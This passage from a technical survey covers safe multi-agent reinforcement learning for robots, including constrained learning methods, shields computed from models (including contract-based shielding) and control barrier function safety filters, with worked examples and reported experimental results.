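A second test used eight agents in a congestion game with two states, one labelled safe and one unsafe. It provides little evidence about the constraint because, under the printed settings, the expected cost cannot exceed the budget of 0.5. The agents can incur the cost of 1 only if they start in the unsafe state, which happens half the time.

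### Learning at the same time

Turn-taking requires a schedule that all the agents follow, and most of them keep their policies fixed while one learns. Jordan and colleagues remove the schedule by having all the agents update at the same time. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost, but not the other agents' actions. Each update includes a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one, so no agent's environment changes much at a time. Jordan and colleagues prove that the agents reach an approximate Nash policy using a number of samples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The constraint is again a limit on expected cost.

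Jordan and Kamgarpour study simultaneous updates in games without states that change over time. They add the logarithm of the remaining slack to each agent's objective, as in the single-agent barrier method described earlier. The step size must account for the combined effect of all agents' updates. In the 2 by 2 game, suppose both agents choose action 2 with probability 0.70, for a cost of 0.49. Either agent alone could safely raise its probability to 0.714, but if both did so, the cost would be 0.51, exceeding the limit.

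With step sizes that adapt to the remaining slack, the method provably converges to an ε-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³. The proof requires the agents to start within the constraint and to know the exact gradients, meaning the exact effect of a small policy change on reward and cost. It therefore does not cover a robot that estimates these effects from noisy trials. The method also fails when a hard constraint is expressed as a zero budget, because the remaining slack is then zero at every safe policy and its logarithm is minus infinity.

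### Optimistic learning by two opponents

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a Lagrangian method can work for two players who share a budget, where one tries to maximise a reward and the other to minimise it. Each player has its own state, and its movements depend only on its own actions. Neither knows its transition probabilities at the start.

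After each episode, the players update their estimates of these probabilities and adjust their policies. They are optimistic, which means they search among all transition probabilities still consistent with the data, including ones that make a policy look better or safer than it is. This encourages exploration, but it is the opposite of the pessimistic rule that the explorers in the previous section used to certify a place as safe.

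As usual in a Lagrangian method, the penalty weight rises after a constraint violation. Either player can cause a violation, so a designer has to decide whom to penalize, and Ding and colleagues penalize both.

Strong duality is not a problem here because the total cost is the sum of one cost per player. Such a sum can represent the use of a shared energy supply, but not collisions. Suppose two robots arrive at the aisle, each entry costs 1, and the budget is 1. If each robot independently enters with probability 1/2, the expected total cost is 1 and the constraint holds, yet both robots enter a quarter of the time. No sum of separate costs can assign a positive cost when both robots enter and zero cost when only one does.

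Ding and colleagues measure violations by adding up (cost − budget) over all T episodes and setting a negative total to zero. They prove that this total is at most of the order

(X + Y) L √(T (A + B)),

where X and Y are the players' numbers of states, A and B their numbers of actions, and L the episode length. The average overspend per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The same bound applies to regret, the total amount by which the players fall short of an equilibrium.

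This is a weak form of safety during learning, because an episode below the budget can cancel one above it. If the budget is 1 and a pair of players has an expected cost that alternates between 0 and 2, the total violation is zero after every second episode, although half of the episodes use twice the budget. The bound can also take many episodes to become informative. With 100 states, 5 actions per player and 20 steps per episode, it exceeds the largest possible total violation until about 100,000 episodes have passed, even if we ignore constants and logarithms.

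The theorem assumes that some joint policy stays strictly below the budget, which rules out a budget of zero. It does not assume that the players know such a policy. They start by choosing all actions with equal probability, so nothing prevents violations in the first episodes.

### Constraints on every state

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) replaces the budget with a condition on every state. A function h(x) is non-negative in acceptable states and negative in the failure set. For two robots, h could be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed, so the condition can express collisions directly. In the paper's setting, the agents cooperate, the dynamics are deterministic, and every agent observes the full state.

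Each agent has two policies. The safety policy tries only to avoid failure, and the task policy pursues reward. To evaluate the joint safety policy from a state x, Li and Azizan use the lowest discounted value of h along the path that follows:

V(x) = min γᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ) over all future steps t.

If the path enters the failure set, V is negative. For γ = 0.9 and h = −1 at the failure, V is about −0.66 if the failure comes at step 3 and −0.31 if it comes at step 10. The states where V is not negative form a controlled invariant set, which the system never leaves while it follows the safety policy. This set is part of the viability kernel.

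The agents improve the safety policy one after another, in random order, and each accounts for the previous agents' new choices. As in the turn-taking algorithm, this avoids checking every joint action. Li and Azizan prove that V never decreases in any state, so the known safe set never shrinks. The process ends when no agent can raise V by changing only its own safety policy.

The final set can be smaller than the viability kernel, because some escapes require two agents to change their actions together. For example, two robots carrying a shelf towards a wall can avoid it if both turn, but if only one turns, they drop the shelf immediately. When both plan to go straight, neither can improve the outcome alone. The algorithm may then err on the side of caution and classify the state as unsafe, although a joint turn would save the shelf.

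The agents then take turns improving their task policies inside the known safe set. Each picks the highest-value action that keeps the next state in the set, given what the others do. At the aisle, if A enters, B's only safe action is to wait, but if A waits, B may enter. Each robot's permitted actions thus depend on the other agents' choices rather than on a fixed local list. Li and Azizan prove that every agent always has at least one permitted action, because its previous action or its safety policy's action remains available.

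The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase the team's reward by changing only its own policy while keeping its actions safe. This may not be the best outcome. Suppose the team earns 5 if B goes first and 3 if A goes first. If A is already set to enter, B cannot safely enter, and A would lower the reward by waiting, so the team stays at 3.

This guarantee comes closest to a hard constraint of any in this section because it needs no slack and holds at every step. Each intermediate task policy is also safe from any state in the current safe set, provided that all agents follow their assigned policies. If one agent deviates from its policy, the other agents' actions may no longer be safe.

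The theorem does not cover exploration, however, because the algorithm must know where each joint action leads to compute V. An agent that must learn this by trial could enter the failure set before it has any safe set to stay in. The algorithm also starts with an empty safe set and an arbitrary safety policy, which is harmless when planning with an exact model but would be dangerous on a real robot.

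For large continuous problems, Li and Azizan replace the exact calculation with neural networks and the list of permitted actions with a Lagrange multiplier. The theorem does not apply to this version. In simulations where several agents control the joints of a running robot, the robot far exceeded the speed limit early in training and only later learned to stay within it.

The definition of V makes approximation errors especially risky. On a path that stays safe forever, the discount factor shrinks the later values of h towards zero. Every safe state therefore has a value of exactly zero, which is the boundary between safe and unsafe values, and a small error in a network can change its classification. Li and Azizan mention that their iteration scheme also works with versions of the formula that add the term (1 − γ)h(x). This term gives states well inside the safe set a positive value, which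 leaves some room for error.

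## Guarantees computed from a model: shields for one agent and for teams

A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Designers compute it from a model of the environment before learning starts, so it protects the agent from the first training step. If the model is correct, the shield guarantees that the hard constraint holds. Teams are harder to shield because each agent needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of allowed actions must be safe. A list that must be safe whatever the other agents do may exclude the best safe behaviour or even be empty. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem in small simulated tasks by giving each agent a promise to keep and checking all the promises together.

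### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The designer first writes the rule in the safety part of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always", as in "always no collision", and "weak until", as in "the robot stays out of the cold store until the door opens". The safety part covers rules whose violations can all be detected after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety rule, because after any finite number of steps the robot may still deliver the parcel later.

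Software then turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the robot's behaviour one step at a time. The automaton for the cold store has three states: the door has not opened yet, the door has opened, and the robot has broken the rule.

The next step combines the automaton with a model of the environment. The model needs only the features that matter for safety. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), two agents move along a row of six cells, and the model for avoiding collisions tracks only the distance between them. The agents must still learn everything else, such as where the rewards are.

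An algorithm then looks for states from which a violation may be unavoidable. It treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst outcome of every action. It first removes the states that break the rule. Then it removes every state in which each action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove.

Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf at 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. At speed 2 with no free cell ahead, it crashes even if it brakes, because it still moves one cell. It also crashes at speed 3 with at most one free cell. The algorithm removes these three states in the first round. In the second round, it removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking there leads to speed 2 with no free cell, and in the third it removes no states.

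The remaining states are the viability kernel of this small model, and the shield allows only actions that keep the robot inside it. With three free cells, the robot must brake at speed 3, while at speed 2 it may brake or keep its speed but not accelerate.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. Agents trained with a post-shield often receive a penalty for each replaced action, so that they learn to propose safe actions.

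Either way, as with the Guardian, the guarantee does not depend on how good the policy is, so it covers training as well as deployment. It also holds at any temperature, because the agent never carries out a forbidden action.

### Risky actions and uncertain models

In many real systems, every action carries some risk. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, therefore also computes shields with a risk threshold. An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky actions.

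A shield that limits only the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash 5% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to its starting point, from which it could also drive on safely. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the manoeuvre every time, so a robot that tries it 15 times has a 54% chance of crashing.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget for the episode. The budget q becomes part of the state. When the agent takes an action a, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to each possible next state, subject to

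Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q.

No state may receive a budget below the smallest violation probability achievable from it, which is 1 for a crash. With a budget of 0.05, the robot can try the manoeuvre once, but this uses up the whole budget, so if it survives, it must avoid all further risk. The paper proves that the probability of a violation in an episode never exceeds the initial budget, during training or afterwards. With a budget of 0.05, about 500 of 10,000 training episodes could still include a violation. With a budget of zero, the method is almost the same as an ordinary shield.

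The budget calculation requires the exact transition probabilities, and estimating them from data can be dangerous. If a robot has never skidded in 100 test drives, the simplest estimate of its skidding probability is zero, but the data are also compatible with a probability of almost 3%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that shields based on such point estimates can violate their limits.

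Their own method computes a range for each probability that matters for safety, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. The shield then keeps the risk within the limit even for the worst values in these ranges. They prove that it admits exactly the policies that are safe under all these values. The shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the ranges. The data must come from earlier operation or a simulator, because collecting them on the robot without a shield would be unsafe exploration.

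No finite number of test drives can show that a skid is impossible, so a designer who wants certainty has to know the possible outcomes in advance. An ordinary shield needs a list of these outcomes but not their probabilities. If the list omits a possible outcome, such as a skid, the guarantee fails.

### One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first extend shielding to teams with a central shield, which treats the team as one agent choosing joint actions. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few individual actions as possible. For example, if one agent stays put and its neighbour tries to move into its cell, the shield keeps the neighbour in place and gives it a small penalty.

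A central shield can allow every safe joint action, but it has to communicate with all the agents at every step. Its size also grows with the product of the agents' states. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute one for a line of three cars, two of them controlled by agents, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the largest allowed gap between cars from 200 to 50, the computation took 78 minutes.

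To handle more agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into blocks and compute a factored shield for each. A shield monitors only the agents currently in its block. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If the next shield rejects the request, for instance because the cell across the border is occupied, the agent stays where it is. Its current shield therefore cannot let another agent into the same cell until the first one has left.

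In tests with two agents on four maps, neither central nor factored shields allowed any collisions. The agents usually took slightly longer to reach their targets with factored shields than with a central one, for example 14.0 steps instead of 12.0 on one map. Two further tests used four agents and 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, the agents collided about 207 times in the first test and 14,419 times in the second. With factored shields, they never collided, but in the second test they earned less reward than the unshielded agents. Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for a shield because some unshielded agents on two of the maps stopped trying to reach their targets.

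Factored shields help less when many robots crowd into one block, because the block's shield must cover all their joint actions. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge when agents come close and split when they separate. Brorholt and colleagues object that such methods look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely.

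### When only (1,1) is unsafe

Robots that cannot communicate need separate shields, each with its own list of allowed actions. Adalat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The two robots at the narrow aisle are in this situation, with 1 meaning "enter" and 0 meaning "wait". Suppose the team earns the most reward from (1,0), where agent 1 enters and agent 2 waits.

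| How the lists are made | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action must be safe with some action of the other agent | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | All four, including (1,1) |
| Each action must be safe with every action of the other agent | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 1 has right of way | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) |
| Agent 2 has right of way | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0) and (0,1) |

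The rule in the first row is too weak, as Brorholt and colleagues show with the same example. Action 1 is safe for either agent if the other chooses 0, so both lists include 1 and the agents can collide. The rule in the second row is too strict. Action 1 is unsafe for either agent if the other also chooses it, so both agents must always wait and the team loses its best safe action.

If each agent has its own list of allowed actions, the two lists cannot allow all three safe joint actions without also allowing (1,1). A single agent always has one most permissive shield, which allows every action that any valid shield allows. Two agents with separate shields can have several options that cannot be combined, like the two right-of-way rules in the table, so a person or an algorithm has to choose one.

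Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice arbitrarily. Their algorithm starts from a central shield and picks one safe joint action for each state. It then tries to add individual actions one at a time, keeping each only if all the joint actions it makes possible are safe. Starting from (0,0), it can add 1 for agent 1, because (1,0) is safe, but must then reject 1 for agent 2, because this would allow (1,1). The result gives agent 1 the right of way and keeps the best joint action, (1,0). But the algorithm does not take rewards into account, and if it happens to consider agent 2 first, agent 2 gets the right of way and (1,0) is lost.

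The agents must also be able to track the shield's state without seeing each other's actions, so the algorithm rejects any new action that would leave an agent unsure which state comes next. At worst, each agent has only one action per state, which is safe but leaves nothing to learn. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid tasks with these shields during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The agents don't need to communicate while they operate, but designers still have to compute the central shield first.

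### Robots that see different things

The method also assumes that all agents can work out the same safety-relevant information. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that most real tasks do not satisfy this assumption.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) build shields for agents that see only part of a grid. Each agent's shield lists every situation compatible with the agent's observations so far and allows only actions that suit all of them. Because the shield keeps track of past steps, even blind agents can follow a sequence of moves that the designer has planned.

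The table shows results for agents that chose randomly among their allowed actions on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. The other runs presumably ended without the agents reaching all their targets.

| Agents | How far they see | Collision | No action certified as safe | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
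| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3, no shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The shields prevented all collisions, but in some settings they often had no action they could certify as safe. A real robot would still have to do something then, and the guarantee would no longer cover it. A more cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but it mostly kept the agents in place. With that shield, two agents that could see two cells reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs.

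### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues let one agent's shield rely on guarantees about other agents. In their main example, cars follow each other in a line, and each must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 to the car in front. A separate shield cannot guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it, and after a crash both cars are out of control.

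They solve this by computing the shields in order, starting with the last car. That car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it never hits the car in front without assuming anything. The next car's shield can then rely on that guarantee, and so on up the line. The cars do not need to communicate while driving, because the designers decide in advance what each shield guarantees.

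The order prevents circular arguments, which are unsound in general. For example, if robot B never collides with robot A, then A never collides with B, and the reverse is also true, because a collision always involves both robots. These two claims hold for any two robots, so together they don't prove that A and B will never collide.

Brorholt and colleagues computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They trained the cars one at a time and observed no violations. The trained cars scored 26,435 on a measure that adds up the gaps between cars (lower is better), compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. A standard learning method without a shield scored 16,854 in its best run, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Many of its other runs scored above 100,000 because of penalties for violations.

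In a second test, ten units of a chemical plant had to avoid overflowing or running dry. Computing the shields took less than a second, and the shielded units had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded ones.

The designer must supply both the guarantees and the order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable guarantees "an art". Some systems have no suitable order. If the same cars drove around a ring, every car would depend on the one behind it, and no car could come first.

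### Checking all the promises at once

Contract shielding removes the need for an order. A contract assigns each agent one promise, written in the safety part of LTL, and the promises must together imply the team's rule. For the two agents that must avoid (1,1), one possible contract has agent 2 promise always to choose 0 and agent 1 promise nothing.

Adalat and colleagues then check whether the agents can keep all their promises using separate lists of allowed actions:

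1. They turn each promise into an automaton and combine all the automata with a model of the environment.
2. They remove every combined state in which an agent has broken its promise.
3. In each remaining state, they look for a set of non-empty lists, one per agent, such that every combination of listed actions leads to a remaining state, whatever the outcome. They remove the states for which no such lists exist.
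4. They repeat the third step until nothing changes.

The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state remains at the end. In each remaining state, it gives each agent its own list of actions, choosing the lists that have the most actions in total. Each agent must be able to tell from its observations which list applies.

The agents now rely on each other in a circle, but the argument is sound because each step relies only on the step before it. At the start, no agent has broken a promise. If that is true at one step and every agent picks from its list, it is also true at the next, because the algorithm has checked every combination. It therefore stays true as long as the agents keep to their lists. For the cars on the ring, the check would establish that if all gaps are safe now and all cars obey their lists, all gaps will be safe a moment later. Both empty claims about robots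 A and B would fail, because the algorithm checks where their actions lead.

If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either action, so the team can use (1,0). Another contract could require agent 1 to wait instead. The method still cannot allow all three safe joint actions in the same state, but it can give the learner several contracts to choose from.

This flexibility can be enough to reach the best safe result. In the paper's setting, where all agents see the full state, some optimal safe policy is deterministic. It uses only one joint action in each state, and separate lists can always allow a single joint action. Adalat and colleagues prove that contract shielding loses no reward if at least one certified contract allows an optimal policy.

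### Choosing a contract while learning

Before training, a program goes through a limited set of short promises and keeps the contracts that pass the check. During training, a bandit algorithm chooses among these contracts. It repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, and balances trying new options against using those that have done well.

The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average team reward. After trying every contract once, it picks the one with the highest value of

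m + β √( ln(1 + N) / n ),

where m is the contract's average reward, n is the number of blocks it has had, and N is the total number of blocks for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few trials. Because the policies keep improving, old results become misleading, so the algorithm multiplies all past counts and rewards by 0.95 after each block. A result from 14 blocks ago therefore counts about half as much as a new one.

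Exploring this way does not put safety at risk, because all the contracts are certified and the agents switch contracts only between episodes. However, the agents must communicate between blocks during training to agree on the contract. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm finds the best contract.

### The warehouse queue and five other tasks

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms on six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The algorithms included unshielded learners, Lagrangian methods and learners with ordinary separate shields, whose lists must be safe against anything the other agents do. The paper calls these shields "factorised", but they divide the team by agent, not by area of the map. A centrally shielded learner that controlled all agents showed how much reward was possible with full coordination.

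| Task | Rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Does an ordinary separate shield exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Rail traffic | No train gets stuck | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Grid routing | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Doors and pressure plates | The runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | No |
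| Warehouse queue | Do not block a loaded robot | 1,369 | 16 | No |

Where ordinary separate shields exist, contract shielding earned more reward than those shields and came close to the centrally shielded learner. In the task with doors, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. An ordinary shield must keep the runner safe even if the others step off their plates, so the researchers could only use a substitute that kept the runner out of the doorways. Under the certified contract, the two agents holding the doors commit to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

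The warehouse task uses RWARE, a simulator in which robots fetch requested shelves. Two robots work in a small warehouse with three columns of shelves, and each sees only one cell in each direction. At each step, a robot can do nothing, drive forward, turn left or right, or pick up or put down a shelf. An unloaded robot breaks the rule if it is in the cell directly ahead of a robot carrying a requested shelf and is still blocking that robot after both have acted.

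Whether the unloaded robot is still in the way depends on what both robots do in that step. Adalat and colleagues explain that in some states, no action of the unloaded robot is safe against every action of the loaded one. Its list of allowed actions would then be empty, so no ordinary separate shield exists. A contract shield only has to be safe against the actions that the loaded robot's list allows. The two lists can then be chosen so that every combination of allowed actions clears the way or avoids the conflict.

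The search certified 16 contracts for this task. None contains a promise stricter than the team's rule, which suggests that the joint check made the difference here, not extra promises. Trying each contract once takes 160 of the roughly 5,000 episodes in a run. Training took an average of 0.96 hours with contracts, excluding the time needed to certify them, and 0.90 hours with the same learner and no shield.

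The result shows that contracts can give robots a shield where the ordinary method fails, but it provides little evidence about physical collisions. The simulator resolves conflicting moves itself, so the robots never crash, and a violation only means that one of them holds up the queue. The experiment also cannot show how much reward contracts add over ordinary separate shields, because no such shields exist for this task.

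### What shields require

Every method in this section that offers certainty needs a finite model that includes all possible outcomes. For a real robot, designers have to divide positions and speeds into a finite number of cells, and the model must be correct for every point within a cell. Control-theoretic filters avoid this by working with continuous positions and speeds. Pranger and Könighofer think few researchers use shields mainly because convenient software is lacking. They write that with TempestPy, the main remaining task is building the model. The model must also cover every agent in the space. A contract binds only agents that follow their lists, so designers have to model a person or a faulty robot as an opponent that might do anything.

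Without a model, agents can try to learn a shield from experience, but they lose the guarantee. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to predict which actions each agent can safely take. This greatly reduced violations in their tests, but the network needs examples of violations to learn from. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, but a robot already too close to a shelf to stop has none.

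A shield that changes during training can also make learning unstable. Melcer and colleagues saw policies in which the most likely action was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the second. If the shield then blocked that action, the next update was so large that it caused numerical errors. An entropy bonus did not fully solve the problem, because a policy can have substantial entropy with two likely actions even if the others have almost no chance of being chosen. They therefore also limited how much the probabilities could differ.

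Contract shielding has two further limits. The program selects only from a given set of promises, so it may miss the contract that allows the best policy. In the experiments, it searched only very short formulas and stopped after a fixed number of contracts. The check also has to cover the team's joint states combined with the states of all the automata, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. No task in the experiments had more than three learning agents.

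## Guarantees from control theory: safety filters and reachable sets

A safety filter corrects a learned action before the robot carries it out. It changes the action as little as possible while keeping a measure of safety, the control barrier function, from falling below zero. Like a shield, it protects the robot starting with the first training step if the model is correct, but unlike a shield, it works with continuous positions and speeds. In a team, the safety of a filtered action also depends on what the neighbours do at the same moment. The proofs therefore assume that all robots follow the same rule and that every filter always has a solution, though in a crowd a filter may have no solution.

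### How fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is non-negative if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For a robot near a shelf, h could be the distance to the shelf minus the smallest distance the designers allow. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, give the standard definition. In every safe state, the robot must have an action for which

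dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A robot with plenty of room may approach the shelf quickly, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all. A theorem guarantees that a robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition stays safe forever, as long as its actions do not jump when the state changes slightly.

Real controllers act in steps. The corresponding rule limits how much of the margin the robot may use up in one step:

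h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state),

where α is now a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.6, a robot with a margin of 1 metre may advance 0.6 metres, then 0.24, then about 0.1. The margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

At each step, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy proposes:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to the rule.

If the policy proposes to advance 0.3 metres, the filter does not change the action. If it proposes 0.9 metres forward and 0.2 sideways, the filter cuts the forward part to 0.6 and keeps the sideways part. For many robot models, the rule is linear in the action, so the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. As with a shield, the guarantee does not depend on the policy, provided nothing adds noise to the action after the filter.

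Robots that need time to brake require a more careful choice of h, because no action can immediately slow their approach to the shelf. One option is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the shelf, v is the speed, b is the maximum braking deceleration, and v²/(2b) is the braking distance. Under full braking, d and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the rule can always be satisfied.

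Another solution is a high-order barrier function, which applies the rule twice, once to the distance and once to the resulting limit on speed. The braking it requires can exceed what the robot is capable of. With α(h) = h in both applications, a robot 2.5 metres from the shelf and moving towards it at 2 metres per second would have to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the filter has no solution, even though the robot could stop within 2 metres.

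### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes the states from which the robot can still stay safe. For each state, it finds the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(s) = max over controllers of ( min over future times t of h(sₜ) ).

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes the classical method as dynamic programming. The method starts with V = h and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the smaller of h(s) and the highest value of V that the robot can reach in the next step.

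For the braking robot, with h equal to the distance d, the result is V = d − v²/(2b), which is also the barrier function that subtracts the braking distance. Reachability is thus a systematic way to find barrier functions that always leave the robot a safe action.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Describing the relative position and velocity of two robots on a floor takes four numbers. With 100 possible values for each, the computer has to evaluate 100 million states. A third robot adds four more numbers, which raises the total to 10¹⁶ states. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints* computes such barrier functions for pairs of agents, which guarantees that each pair can avoid a collision. It adds a separate layer to handle several constraints at once.

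### Two robots at 1.5 metres

Suppose two robots face each other 1.5 metres apart and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. Their margin is 1 metre, and the rule lets it shrink by at most 60% per step. In the next step, the robots can therefore close the distance by at most 0.6 metres between them, leaving a margin of at least 0.4 metres.

| What each robot does | A advances | B advances | Distance afterwards |
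|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the other stands still | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Takes half the allowance | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.9 m |
| A has priority | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0.9 m |
| A takes half, B has no filter | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |

In the first row, both robots obey the rule as each applies it, but they end up too close together. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) identifies the general problem that the constraint on one agent's action depends on the action its neighbour is choosing at the same time.

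The effect of this mistake depends on how much of the margin each robot can use per step. Two allowances of 60% add up to 120%, more than the whole margin. If the filters ran ten times as often and each robot could use at most 6% per step, the two robots together would use at most 12% per step, and the margin would stay positive. Fast filters therefore make the mistake harmless for robots that can change their speed instantly, but robots with inertia cannot correct it so easily.

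Splitting the allowance is safe but sometimes wasteful. If B is parked, A still advances only 0.3 metres, although 0.6 would be safe. Giving A priority avoids this waste, but the robots must agree on which one has priority. Neither method works if B has no filter. When B drives 0.9 metres towards A, as in the last row, A would have to back up 0.3 metres to satisfy the rule.

The robots can also obey the rule but block each other. If they keep splitting the allowance, the distance between them falls from 1.5 to 0.9, 0.66 and 0.56 metres, and approaches 0.5. In a narrow aisle, they end up face to face, and neither reaches its destination. This deadlock can happen even on an open floor if both policies propose to drive straight ahead, because the filters shorten the movement but add no sideways step.

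### Crowds that leave no safe action

A robot with several neighbours has to satisfy several rules at once. Suppose three neighbours surround a robot, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each is already at the minimum distance and moves 0.2 metres closer. The robot would have to move at least 0.2 metres away from each of them, which is impossible because the components of any movement in these three directions add up to zero. The filter therefore has no solution, although the neighbours could have avoided the problem by stopping.

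A filter is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. Researchers are still working on this property for teams. For example, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses recursively feasible barrier functions.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) presented an early safety filter for teams, which extended a single-agent safety layer from 2018. The original layer assumed that only one constraint matters at a time and that a safe action always exists. With several agents, more than one constraint is usually active and a safe action may not exist, so the extended filter does not enforce hard constraints.

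Their safety layer uses one neural network per constraint to estimate how that constraint will change after the next joint action. It then picks the joint action closest to the agents' proposals that satisfies all the estimated constraints. This hard version fails to intervene if no such action exists. The soft version may exceed each limit by ε, with a penalty of 1,000 per unit. If the penalty is high enough, the soft version gives the same answer as the hard version whenever a solution exists, and otherwise picks an action that violates the constraints as little as possible.

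Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. Under normal conditions, neither version allowed any collisions during or after training. They then tested the versions with random disturbances after each step and, separately, with agents that could start in unsafe positions. The hard version encountered constraints with no solution in 56.7% of episodes with disturbances and 20.9% with unsafe starts. The table gives the average number of collisions in 8,000 training episodes.

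| Version | Disturbances | Unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 194,844 | 174,267 |
| Hard constraints | 112,190 | 27,210 |
| Soft constraints | 3,899 | 3,977 |

The soft version was much safer because it always returned an action, but it earned the lowest reward of the three when agents started in unsafe states. Neither version guarantees safe exploration. The networks give only estimates, and the researchers trained them on data from agents acting at random. On real robots, collecting that data would cause collisions. The algorithm also adds exploration noise after the safety layer, so the agents do not carry out exactly the layer's output.

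### Barrier functions in traffic

Ahmad and colleagues derive their barrier functions from a model of the vehicle, so they can apply the filter from the start of training. A learned policy chooses among five skills for each car: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lanes to the left or right. A quadratic program then computes the steering and acceleration that carry out the skill within the barrier constraints. The constraints keep the car on the road and require a gap from other cars that grows with speed. Learning adjusts some settings of the program, such as how fast the margin may shrink, but not the form of the constraints.

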